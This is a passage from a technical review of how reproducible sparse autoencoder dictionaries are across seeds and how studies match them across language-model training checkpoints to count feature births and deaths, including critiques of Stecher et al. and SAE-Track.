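Experiments with artificial data suggest that widening a dictionary may improve agreement between seeds until it has enough latents to represent every true direction, and reduce agreement after that. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 80 known directions and fitted dictionaries of 160 latents. The latents had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true directions, but only 0.77 with the latents of other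 seeds. A dictionary with more latents than it needs can represent one true direction in several acceptable ways, and which one it learns depends on the seed. When Song and colleagues instead used 800 true directions and only 80 latents, agreement between seeds fell to 0.60, because no dictionary had enough latents to represent every direction.

### Why 30% and 75% are not comparable

The mean reappearance probability is also the share of latents expected to match in a single other dictionary. However, the 75% from GPT-2 and the 30% from Llama rest on different definitions of a match, so they don't show that GPT-2 dictionaries are two and a half times as reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues accept any latent in the other dictionary whose decoder direction is close enough. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder vectors to be close and the encoder and decoder pairings to agree.

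*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* scores the same dictionaries by both rules and shows how much the choice of rule can matter. For dictionaries trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, 48% of latents had a match by decoder cosine alone and 1.7% by the strict rule. On Pythia-70M, the figures were under 10% and under 2% without a penalty on the weights, and about 50% and 35% with one. The ratio between the two rules varies too much for a fixed factor to convert one figure into the other.

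The dictionaries differ too. The Llama dictionary has eight times as many latents as the GPT-2 ones, comes from a far larger model and describes the output of an MLP block, not the residual stream. The stricter rule may also have reduced measured agreement less for Paulo and Belrose than on MNIST, since encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated in their dictionaries. Scoring both sets by one rule would show how much of the gap comes from the rule.

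A third figure in this literature, 0.80, is the average cosine between paired latents in TopK dictionaries of Pythia-160M, so it does not mean that 80% of the latents match. Song and colleagues report it as evidence that high consistency is possible. It is a favourable estimate, because they chose the settings for each type of dictionary that gave the highest agreement.

The studies also disagree about whether TopK or L1 dictionaries are more reproducible. Song and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries were, whereas the two other groups found the reverse. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note the conflict in *Ablating Archetypes* without settling it, and mention one suggested explanation, that the studies' dictionaries had different shares of dead latents. The breakdown in the 2025 preprint of Song's study, *Position*, fits that explanation. The L1 dictionary had many more latents that almost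 never fired, which lowered its average. A comparison restricted to latents in regular use might come out differently, so researchers who report a figure for seed instability should also report how many latents were dead or nearly dead and whether the figure includes them.

### What the unstable latents are

Gerasimov and colleagues asked whether unstable latents are failures of training or carry some real information. They began with firing rates and found that unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The preprint by Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) shows the same tendency in a TopK dictionary of Pythia-160M. Latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while the few that fired most often averaged 0.96. However, Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unmatched latents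 that fired more often than latents with a partner in every dictionary.

Unstable latents also tend to respond to spelling. Typical automatic descriptions of them mention the letters "Tro" at the start of a word, or surnames beginning with "Hart". Stable latents more often respond to constructions such as "so as to" or to groups of related words, such as words for peace and calm. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4% and 32%, respectively. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart in 88 of 100 cases.

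Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much the stable and unstable latents contribute by setting some of them to zero and recomputing the reconstruction. Unstable latents fire less often, so they removed four of them for every stable latent removed in the other condition. Based on average firing rates, this takes away about 1.6 times as many firings as removing the stable latents. Explained variance still dropped only slightly without the unstable latents, and far more without the stable ones. The result was similar when they put the reduced reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

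Unstable latents may still be useful. Removing a latent measures only what it adds while most of the others stay in place, and several latents can compensate for one another. In a separate experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary out of highly reproducible latents and trained it a little further. Some latents then moved to less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

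Longer training removes some of the instability but not all. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained dictionaries on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by the twentieth pass through the data, but agreement between TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than a thousand passes. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction levels off will therefore see more disagreement than longer training would leave.

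In the last control, Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights and trained dictionaries on it in the same way. The share of stable latents collapsed, and unstable latents dominated across a wide range of cosine thresholds. The architecture and the text were the same in both cases, so the reproducibility of the ordinary dictionaries must depend on something GPT-2 acquired in training.

Automatic descriptions would not have revealed the difference, because many latents of the random model also received high scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about such scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* and recommend using random baselines routinely.

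### Several bases for one subspace

Two dictionaries can also disagree about individual directions while describing the same part of activation space. Let $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ be perpendicular directions of length one in the first dictionary, and suppose the second contains these instead:

$$b_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2a_1 + 2a_2 - a_3), \quad b_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-a_1 + 2a_2 + 2a_3), \quad b_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2a_1 - a_2 + 2a_3)$$

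These are also perpendicular and of length one, and they span the same three-dimensional space. Every cosine between an $a$ and a $b$ is either 0.67 or −0.33, so no pair matches at a threshold of 0.7. But $a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = b_1 + b_2 + b_3$, so an activation that contains all three features at equal strength has the same coefficients in either dictionary. The activation $2a_1 + a_2 + a_3$ equals $\tfrac{5}{3}b_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}b_2 + \tfrac{5}{3}b_3$. Both versions use three latents whose values add up to 4. Neither dictionary does better than the other on reconstruction error, the L1 penalty or the TopK limit.

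The two dictionaries are no longer equally good when a feature occurs alone. To rebuild $a_1$ by itself, the second dictionary would need a value of −1/3 for $b_2$, but ReLU outputs can't be negative. Training can therefore find the first set of directions if the data contain enough such cases. If the features nearly always occur together, the result depends on the random starting weights. This is called basis ambiguity, because the data determine the subspace but not the directions within it.

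Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether such ambiguity could produce unstable latents. They made an artificial dictionary of 100 directions in 32 dimensions, of which 80 were generic and the other 20 all lay in one plane. They then trained TopK dictionaries from several seeds on activations that were each the sum of eight randomly drawn directions. Nearly every trained dictionary recovered the 80 generic directions almost exactly. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25, and the latents assigned to them resembled the true directions poorly. As a group, however, those latents occupied fewer dimensions than the rest, and their subspaces overlapped between seeds clearly more than expected by chance.

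The dictionaries must be recovering the plane only partially. Twenty directions spread evenly around a plane are 18 degrees apart, so each would be within 9 degrees of a direction in any other dictionary with the same arrangement. The cosine threshold of 0.7 allows 46 degrees, so nearly all of them would match. But the reappearance probability is 0.25, so many of the latents must lean out of the plane or go unused.

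A further test on the same data supports the idea of ambiguity. Gerasimov and colleagues took the activations for which exactly one unstable latent fired, subtracted what the other latents explained, and clustered the remainder. The cluster centres lay much closer to the true directions than the original latents did. But when they fixed these centres as directions in the dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction did not improve, so the training objective did not favour the true directions.

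The evidence from GPT-2 points the same way but is weaker. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of each group of latents, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors occupies. Out of 768 dimensions, it was about 450 to 500 for unstable latents and 620 for equally large sets of stable ones. The leading directions of the unstable group in one dictionary also approximated the unstable group in others well. However, 500 dimensions out of 768 is a much larger share of the space than a plane in 32 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would contain about 65% of the squared length of an average vector. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises in this way.

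Because of basis ambiguity, a latent at one checkpoint can have no match at another even when the model has neither gained nor lost information. If the citation latent at one checkpoint has no match at the next, the later dictionary may still represent the same citations through a different mixture of latents. Comparing the subspaces that groups of latents span could detect this, but it would no longer follow single features.

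### Dictionaries that agree more closely

Some training methods reduce the disagreement. The simplest adds a penalty on the squared weights of the dictionary. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, this penalty raised the shared portion of live latents on Pythia-70M from under 2% to about 35% by the strict rule, but it also left most latents dead. In one case only 1,699 of 16,384 latents stayed live, so the number of shared latents rose from fewer than 330 to roughly 600. The paper suggests that much of the benefit may come from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that a smaller dictionary without the penalty might do as well.

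*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) instead fixes the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors at one, which leaves training with fewer equivalent solutions. On Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries of 65,000 latents trained from different seeds stayed more similar throughout training than those trained without the constraint, and almost no latents died. The constraint is more attractive than a weight penalty for following features because it keeps the rare latents that the penalty would remove.

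*Beyond SAEs* describes the newest proposal, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation problem for every activation. The method finds the best sparse combination of the current directions, then updates the directions. In tests on two vision and two language models, its dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six types of sparse autoencoder. On artificial data, the dictionaries that agreed most between seeds had usually recovered the true directions best, with a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that consistency is worth improving. But the optimisation makes training slower, and adds that time again at every checkpoint.

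Gerasimov and colleagues obtained reproducible dictionaries without changing the training objective. They pooled the latents of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had few unstable latents. But applying this method to 32 checkpoints, with ten source dictionaries at each, would require 320 training runs, and the selection step would exclude any feature that dictionaries find only occasionally.

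Brzozowski and Chung traced the apparent stability of archetypal dictionaries, one of the methods reported to improve agreement, to shared starting weights. Even when two latents have identical decoder directions, they may fire on different text. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that two encoders can share one dictionary, reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents on the same input.

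### What a count of unmatched latents includes

With 16,384 latents and a mean reappearance probability of 0.75, about 4,100 latents should be unmatched even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose that 4,900 latents, or 30%, are unmatched between two checkpoints. If a share $c$ of the features really changed and the rest match at the usual rate, the matched share is $0.75(1 - c)$. This equals 0.70 when $c = 0.067$, or about 1,100 latents, so the raw count would overstate the change more than fourfold. This correction assumes that the features that changed would otherwise have been as reproducible as the rest, which is doubtful if new features tend to be rare.

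The size of the correction depends heavily on the dictionary. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, 46.8% of the latents in a dictionary of 65,536 are unstable, and each of those fails to match at least 95% of the time. At least 44% of the dictionary, or more than 29,000 latents, would then go unmatched even with no change in the model. Two studies of the same training run could report very different numbers of new features because one used wider dictionaries.

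The disagreement probably also changes during training. A model at step 0 has random weights, like the GPT-2 whose dictionaries were barely reproducible, and an early checkpoint is somewhere between that and a finished model. If dictionaries become more reproducible as the model learns, fewer latents will go unmatched between neighbouring checkpoints as training continues, even if the model gains and loses features at a constant rate. A researcher could mistake that drop for features becoming more stable. Measuring the disagreement only at the final checkpoint cannot correct for this, so researchers also need to train more than one dictionary on each early checkpoint they use for the estimate.

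More long lineages would stay intact than the mean matching probability suggests. If every latent had a 75% chance of matching at each step, only 18% of lineages would remain whole after six links. But 52% of the latents in the main GPT-2 setting have a matching probability of at least 0.95, and their lineages would remain whole at least 74% of the time. If these probabilities held at every checkpoint, at least 38% of all lineages would remain whole. Most of these would belong to latents that respond to phrasing or meaning. Lineages of latents for word fragments would break repeatedly, and their apparent births and deaths would be the least informative about the model.

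## Separate dictionaries matched by firing pattern

Researchers can also pair latents by the text they fire on. They run the same passages through both checkpoints, record each latent's value at every token position, and pair the latents whose values rise and fall together. This takes more compute than comparing weights, but the result doesn't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. If training simply rotated every activation vector between two checkpoints, the decoder directions would rotate too. Comparing directions could then fail for every latent, even though each one still fired on the same tokens.

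### Correlation between latents

Let $z_i(t)$ be the value of latent $i$ in the first dictionary at position $t$, and $z'_j(t)$ that of latent $j$ in the second. The usual measure of likeness is the Pearson correlation:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (z_i(t)-\bar z_i)(z'_j(t)-\bar z'_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (z_i(t)-\bar z_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (z'_j(t)-\bar z'_j)^2}}$$

Doubling all the values of one latent leaves $r$ unchanged, so a feature that only grows stronger keeps its match. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) chose correlation for this reason in *Convergent Learning*, where they matched the units of image networks trained from different random weights. They also tried mutual information, which detects any statistical dependence, not just linear ones. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer were the same under both measures.

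Matching by firing pattern works even where a cosine between decoder directions is meaningless. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) pairs latents of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, whose residual streams have 512 and 768 dimensions. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) pairs latents of Pythia-160M with those of Mamba, which has a different architecture. The two models must share a tokenizer, because position $t$ has to be the same token in both.

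If firing strength is ignored, the correlation between two latents that fire rarely is $r \approx o/\sqrt{pq}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of positions on which each fires and $o$ is the share on which both fire. If the two fire equally often, $r$ is the share of each latent's firings that coincide with the other's. If the second fires only where the first does, $o = q$ and $r \approx \sqrt{q/p}$, so a second latent that fires on a quarter of the first's positions has a correlation of about 0.5 with it. An apostrophe latent that splits into three equally common ones has a correlation of about 0.58 with each, but one-to-one pairing leaves two of the three unmatched.

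Li and colleagues found that when one-to-one pairing kept a unit from its best match, its assigned partner was often a much worse one. They suggest that one network might use six units to cover human faces where another uses five, which would leave the sixth paired with an almost unrelated unit.

A high correlation can also be trivial. Lan and colleagues found many pairs that fired most strongly on end-of-text marks, spaces, line breaks and punctuation, and removing these pairs raised the similarity they measured between models. Wang and colleagues found that pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly respond to single tokens. Latents for more complex ideas typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, since two latents can respond to the same theme but fire most strongly on different examples. Any fixed threshold will therefore make simple features look longer-lived than complex ones.

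### Rules for births, deaths and lineages

In *Features have life history. And we should care* (May 2026), Stecher and colleagues applied this kind of matching to training checkpoints. They trained independent TopK dictionaries on four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They then correlated the latents of neighbouring checkpoints over the same 20,000 text positions, paired them with the Hungarian algorithm and kept pairs with $r$ of at least 0.5.

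A latent counts as active if it fires on at least 0.5% of the sampled text, or about 100 of the 20,000 positions. An active latent with no accepted match at the previous checkpoint is a birth, and one with no accepted match at the next checkpoint is a death. Stecher and colleagues call a latent persistent if its lineage, or unbroken chain of matches, covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They report 51 persistent latents in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. The four layers of Pythia-160M had 3,198 active latents at step 1,000 and 2,408 at the end.

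Far more than 51 latents probably lasted to the final checkpoint. Stecher and colleagues took the quarter of latents born by step 1,000 that had the most varied firing patterns, and found that 43% of them lasted. If most latents active at step 1,000 were births, that 43% is more than 300 latents. The paper elsewhere lists two further criteria, a place at the top of a hierarchy of firing patterns and a decoder direction that settles steadily, which would explain the count of 51.

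Of the 51 latents, 37 first appear at step 1,000. That share is 73% when a latent must be present at four or more checkpoints, 86% when it must be present at five or more, and 100% when it must be present at all six. Stecher and colleagues read the rise as a stronger sign of early commitment. But any latent present at all six checkpoints must have been there at step 1,000, so the 100% is guaranteed. The percentages are consistent with the same 37 latents passing each threshold while the stricter rules remove only latents that appeared later.

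### How fast births fall

According to Stecher and colleagues, latents emerge, die and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Much of that ratio could come from the spacing of the checkpoints. Only one of the six intervals, from step 0 to step 1,000, lies within the first 1%, and the other five cover 142,000 steps. Suppose that refitting alone produced the same number $B$ of births in every comparison. The ratio of births per step would then be

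$$\frac{B/1{,}000}{5B/142{,}000} = 28.4$$

So a model that never changed would show a 28-fold fall. The first comparison has another problem, because it starts from random weights. Dictionaries trained on a random model barely agree even with one another, so most latents at step 1,000 would lack a match whatever the model had learned.

Weighting each birth by the number of tokens on which the latent fires gives better evidence that births fall. Weighted this way, births in Pythia-160M total 1.29 million in the first phase of training and 245,000 in the two later phases combined. Uneven spacing doesn't explain a difference in totals. Latents that fail to reappear between seeds also tend to fire rarely, so refitting errors add little to the later totals. The fall is probably real, but 40-fold is a poor estimate of its size.

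### Firing settles before direction

For the persistent latents, Stecher and colleagues measured the distance between neighbouring checkpoints as $1 - r$ for firing and one minus the cosine for the decoder direction. In both models, the firing distance came within 5% of its final value by step 1,000, but the direction distance kept shrinking until the end of training. They conclude that what a latent responds to is fixed early, while its decoder direction takes about a hundred times longer to settle. Xu and colleagues, who used warm-started dictionaries, also saw directions drift late in training.

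Matching by cosine would lose many such latents. Suppose a latent's direction turns by 60 degrees between steps 1,000 and 10,000, while its firing patterns at the two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9. The cosine is 0.5, below the usual threshold of 0.7, so a researcher comparing directions would record that one latent disappeared and a new one appeared. Later in training, when the turns are smaller, the same latent would match every time. The researcher would see heavy turnover followed by stability, even though the latent responded to the same text throughout.

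Part of the contrast between firing and direction comes from how Stecher and colleagues chose the latents. The Hungarian algorithm favors pairs with high correlations and the threshold removes any pair below 0.5, so a tracked latent's firing distance can never exceed 0.5 at any link, while its direction distance has no such limit. A latent whose firing changed a great deal is counted as a death and dropped from the sample. If half of a model's features kept their directions but changed what they respond to, and the other half did the reverse, matching by firing would follow only the second half and show stable firing with moving directions, whereas matching by cosine would follow only the first half and show the opposite. If Stecher and colleagues also required the decoder to settle steadily, they selected for the slow trend in direction as well.

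The selection does not determine the timing. It would have allowed correlations to start at 0.5 and climb to 0.9 over the whole of training, which they didn't. But noise from refitting the dictionaries would also produce a level curve once the real changes had become smaller than the noise. Wang and colleagues trained two sets of dictionaries on one finished Pythia-160M, and each latent's best correlation in the other set averaged 0.81, a firing distance of 0.19 with no change in the model. The timing is also coarse, because Stecher and colleagues used none of the ten Pythia checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000.

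A fairer comparison would pair latents by one measure and score them by the other, then swap the measures. *Beyond SAEs* does this in one order only, pairing latents from dictionaries with different seeds by decoder cosine and then correlating their activations. If Pythia latents paired by direction also had stable firing from step 1,000 onwards, the claim that firing settles first would no longer depend on the matching rule. Either result is plausible, because similar firing does not guarantee similar geometry. Lan and colleagues found sets of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 whose decoder directions scored only 0.03 on a measure of alignment that ignores rotation.

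### Whether the same latents recur

Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with three more independent initialisations for Pythia-160M and two more for Pythia-410M. The number of persistent latents varied by at most 12%, which is a range of 45 to 57 for Pythia-160M. These counts don't show whether the runs found the same latents, since two runs could each find 51 and have none in common.

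It is also unclear whether the initialisations belong to the dictionaries or to the language model. Either is possible, since *PolyPythias* (2025) includes repeat training runs of both models. Either way, the test would be to run the 20,000 positions through each version and correlate the persistent latents of one with those of the other. Stecher and colleagues do not report this correlation. They also report no match rate for two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint, so there is no baseline to subtract from their counts of births and deaths.

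The results of Wang and colleagues suggest how large that baseline might be. The average best correlation was 0.81 between two sets of dictionaries trained on one model, 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different seeds, and 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba. The two Pythia models therefore fall 0.24 short of a perfect correlation, and refitting the dictionaries accounts for 0.19 of that. These averages come from dictionaries of 24,576 latents trained with an L1 penalty, and several latents can share a partner, so the averages can't be converted into a match rate for the TopK dictionaries of Stecher and colleagues.

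Those dictionaries probably agree less, because they had very little training, with a standard budget of 128,000 tokens. Paulo and Belrose, who found that longer training brings seeds closer together, used about 8 billion. Stecher and colleagues give the width of their dictionaries as four times that of the residual stream in one place and 64 times in another. For Pythia-160M that means either 3,072 latents or 49,152, and only the larger size fits latent numbers such as 48,496. At that size, with 32 latents active per token, each latent would have fired about 83 times on average during training.

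Undertraining should inflate the counts of births and deaths, and it could also produce false persistence if the dictionaries for a layer shared their starting weights. Stecher and colleagues replicated the analysis with a larger budget, but again did not report how many individual latents recurred.

### What persistence selects

The best evidence that the matching picks out latents the model uses comes from removing the persistent ones. When Stecher and colleagues removed all 51 persistent latents from Pythia-160M together, the model's loss rose by 1.00 nat, which nearly triples its perplexity (a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token). They estimated that this effect was about 91 times that of removing equally large groups of other latents.

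It is harder to say whether a latent's history adds anything. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, the latents that reappeared across seeds were also the more frequent and influential ones. A latent has a long lineage only if it reappears after refitting at every link, so persistence will favour the same frequent, influential latents. Stecher and colleagues used the same number of latents in each comparison group but did not match the groups on how often the latents fire. When they removed latents one at a time, the effect per firing did not differ between broad and narrow latents.

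Almost all of the effect also comes from the 19 persistent latents without a clear description, many of which respond to Unicode replacement characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. Removing them raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with a wide confidence interval from 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which respond to things like causal nouns and sentence openings, raised it by 0.001 nats.

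Refitting could also explain why persistence is predictable early. Using firing properties at step 1,000, Stecher and colleagues could tell a latent that would persist from one that would not in about four of five pairs. One of the most useful properties was how widely a latent fires, and latents that fire widely are easier to find again in the next dictionary. The prediction is also weaker in practice than the pairwise figure suggests, because only four of the 37 latents that persisted were among the 37 with the highest scores.

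### The collapse at layer 11

The last layer of Pythia-160M, layer 11, provides a case of apparent mass death. It had 612 active latents at step 80,000 and 39 at step 120,000. Read as a history of features, the counts say that the layer lost 94% of its features in 40,000 steps. Stecher and colleagues also measured the layer's activations directly, without any dictionary:

| Step | Active latents | Average vector length | Largest entry | Effective rank |
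|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 838 | 83.9 | 105 | 191 |
| 40,000 | 578 | 93.9 | 138 | 85 |
| 80,000 | 612 | 62.0 | 108 | 84 |
| 120,000 | 39 | 98.8 | 15.3 | 28 |
| 143,000 | 37 | 108.0 | 15.0 | 13 |

Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the vectors grew longer while their largest entry shrank sevenfold. That entry went from about 48 times the size of a typical one to about four times. The variance also became concentrated in far fewer dimensions. At layer 8, the vectors kept getting shorter over the same steps, and the effective rank stayed between 73 and 78.

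These measurements establish that the model itself changed. A shrinking largest entry is not unusual on its own. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) found in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* that in the early and late layers of Pythia models, the ratio of the largest activation to the median tends to peak within the first 60,000 steps and then decline. Layer 11 stands out for how suddenly its largest entry shrank and for the other changes.

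Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot had already found the same kind of break without sparse autoencoders in *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024). In Pythia models of 160 million parameters or fewer, the last layer's vectors abruptly become much more alike late in training, and the models get worse at predicting text from their own training data. Stecher and colleagues, however, report that validation loss fell steadily through the collapse, and conclude that only their analysis of the layer could detect it. Godey and colleagues' results contradict this, because the final Pythia-160M checkpoint does worse than the best earlier one on all the benchmarks they list.

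These results do not show that more than 500 features vanished. The model computes its next-token predictions from the last layer's output, so any distinction that affects a prediction must still be present there. Godey and colleagues measured accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and found 40.3% at the best checkpoint and 38% at the final one. Accuracy would have fallen much further if the last layer had lost nearly everything it represented.

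However, the dictionary had stopped describing the layer. Stecher and colleagues replaced the layer's activations at the final checkpoint with the dictionary's reconstruction, which scored −0.33 on a scale where 1 matches the original model and 0 is as bad as using the average activation everywhere. A dictionary that does worse than a constant can't serve as an inventory of features, and a latent's absence from it is almost no evidence about the model. Stecher and colleagues write that the same 37 or so latents fire on every token. That can't be literally true with $k = 32$, but latents that fire nearly everywhere would mostly describe what all the activations have in common.

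To test whether too little training caused the collapse, they trained the dictionary on ten times as many tokens. It had 38 active latents instead of 37, and its score rose from −0.33 to 0.01. The count barely changed, which supports their view that the collapse comes from the activations rather than from too little training. But the improved score shows that the first dictionary had not finished learning, and 1.28 million tokens is still very few. A dictionary trained for much longer, or with a different $k$, might recover more latents.

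A low effective rank alone does not make a dictionary fail. Layer 11 of Pythia-410M, a middle layer, has an effective rank of only 6 at the end of training, yet its dictionary scores 0.58. Stecher and colleagues attribute the failure in the smaller model to the combined effect of the large entries disappearing and 84% of the variance moving into the directions the model uses to compute its predictions. Those directions held only 39% of the active latents' variance. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by altering the activations.

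The failed dictionary also affects totals for the whole model. Stecher and colleagues group a latent under a persistent one if it fires mostly when the persistent one does. They report that the share of active latents grouped this way grew from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end. The largest jump, from 45% to 62%, came between steps 80,000 and 120,000, when the number of grouped latents rose only from 1,396 to 1,415 while the total number of active latents fell from 3,115 to 2,295. Layer 11 accounted for 573 of the 820 that disappeared. If the total had not changed, the share would still have been 45%.

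## Dictionaries started from the previous checkpoint

When researchers train every dictionary from random weights, some latents go unmatched even if the model has not changed. Xu and colleagues' method, SAE-Track, avoids matching by starting each dictionary from the trained weights of the previous checkpoint's dictionary. This warm start preserves the numbering, so latent 500 at one checkpoint continues latent 500 at the checkpoint before, and researchers can trace its history by looking at what latent 500 responds to at each checkpoint.

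### Procedure and cost

Xu and colleagues initialize the first dictionary randomly and train it on activations from checkpoint 0. They then copy its weights, continue training on activations from the next checkpoint, and repeat this through the rest of the run. In their main example, at layer 4 of Pythia-410M, the first dictionary is trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and all later ones on 15 million each. They use every checkpoint up to step 23,000 and every fifth one after that, so the later dictionaries are 5,000 steps apart.

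The whole series of 57 dictionaries takes about 1.1 billion tokens. Training each on 300 million tokens would take about 17 billion. Warm starts save compute in other settings too. In *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues started from the dictionary of a neighbouring layer, and training converged much faster. According to *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching*, starting from a dictionary transferred from a smaller model can reduce training compute by 50%.

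Starting from the previous checkpoint's dictionary works as long as that dictionary still nearly fits the new activations. If the activations have barely changed, the old weights are already close to a minimum of the new loss, and a little training moves them to it. Training from random weights could end at one of many other minima.

### How far activations can move

Xu and colleagues justify the warm start with an argument about a single training step. Take one token in a fixed text, and let $x_t$ be its activation at some layer after step $t$. This activation depends on $\Theta_t$, the weights of the layers below. Assume that the gradient of the model's loss is never longer than $G$, and that changing the weights by a distance $\delta$ moves the activation by at most $L\delta$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta$ times the gradient, so

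$$\lVert x_t - x_{t-1}\rVert \le L\,\lVert \Theta_t - \Theta_{t-1}\rVert \le \eta L G$$

A small enough learning rate therefore keeps the movement in one step as small as desired. But the dictionaries are not one step apart. Over $N$ steps the individual movements can add up, and the bound becomes

$$\lVert x_{t+N} - x_t\rVert \le N\eta L G$$

Suppose one step can move an activation by at most 0.1% of its length. After 1,000 steps, the bound allows a movement as long as the activation itself, which is enough to turn it by 60 degrees without changing its length. After 5,000 steps, it allows a movement five times as long, so the activation could point in any direction.

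The real movement is probably much smaller, because steps partly cancel. A thousand steps of 0.1% in independent random directions would add up to only about 3%. Xu and colleagues do not estimate $L$ or $G$, so the theorem gives no figure for Pythia. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas EleutherAI trained Pythia with Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient. They acknowledge that real training may depart from the theorem, and present the theorem as motivation for the method. Running the same text through two neighbouring checkpoints and measuring how far the activations moved would directly test the assumption that they move little.

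### Maintained, shifted and grouped latents

Xu and colleagues sampled 256 latents and read the texts on which each fired most strongly at successive checkpoints. They sorted the histories into three patterns:

| Pattern | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Maintained | One token | The same token |
| Shifted | One token | A different token, or a concept |
| Grouped | No clear pattern | A token or a concept |

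Some latents kept firing on the same token but in fewer of its senses. At checkpoint 0, one latent fired on "firm" in any sense, including "hold firm" and "landscape design firm". Between steps 5,000 and 11,000 its examples still included a firm mattress, but by the end all the listed examples were about companies, mostly law firms.

The three patterns do not include a feature that disappears. A warm-started series keeps the same set of indices throughout, so it gives no count of features appearing or disappearing. A feature the model gains can enter the dictionary only through an existing index, where it will look like grouping or shifting. When the model loses a feature, the index for that feature may stop firing, in which case Xu and colleagues exclude it from the analysis. The index may instead come to represent something else and count as shifted.

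One of their measurements does not depend on what an index did along the way. For each latent $i$, they took the 25 text positions where it fired most strongly at the final checkpoint. At every checkpoint $t$, they then computed the average cosine between the model's activations at those positions, and subtracted the average for randomly chosen positions:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{sim}}_i(t) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}_{\text{random}}(t)$$

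Latents for single tokens had high values from the start, while those for concepts rose gradually. This calculation uses only the final dictionary, so it is better evidence than the hand-labelled histories that concepts form gradually. It cannot detect a feature the model had early and later lost, because the text positions come from the end of training.

Xu and colleagues also compared each latent's decoder direction at each checkpoint with its final direction. The cosine similarities were widely spread and mostly low at first, and moved towards 1 as training went on. For individual latents, they marked the checkpoint after which the meaning no longer changed, and found that the direction kept moving noticeably beyond that point. Meaning was judged from the strongest examples, so a latent's weaker activations could still have been changing. Part of the movement may also come from retraining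 the dictionary, which can change a direction even when the model stays the same.

### A changed feature or a reused index

A latent may shift because the model changed the feature, or because the dictionary reassigned the latent's index to another feature.

Suppose latent 500 fires on "century", and the model then develops a strong feature for legal terms that no latent covers. The reconstruction of legal text is now poor. On each token, the squared error pushes the decoder direction of latent $i$ by an amount proportional to

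$$z_i\,(x - \hat{x})$$

Training therefore moves the latent towards whatever the reconstruction lacks, but only on tokens where the latent fires. If latent 500 fires weakly on some legal text, training starts to move it towards legal terms. Its encoder then responds more strongly to that text, which strengthens the effect, and the latent may end up representing legal terms. Index 500 would appear to change from "century" to legal terms, although no feature in the model had changed in that way. The model might still have its "century" feature, represented by another latent or by none.

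Two checks can distinguish these cases. If another latent in the new dictionary has started to fire on "century", the feature probably moved to a different index. If the old version of latent 500 still picks out "century" when applied to the new checkpoint's activations, the model has kept the feature. Xu and colleagues report neither check for their shifted latents.

Warm starts can also make a lost feature seem to persist. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 fires about 3,000 times in 300 million tokens but 150 times in 15 million. If the model drops the feature, there may be too little training to move the latent, so its old direction could remain for several checkpoints. Brzozowski and Chung found that shared starting weights made archetypal dictionaries look stable in a similar way. Neighbouring dictionaries in SAE-Track are also identical before retraining, so their later similarity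 is weak evidence that the model kept its features.

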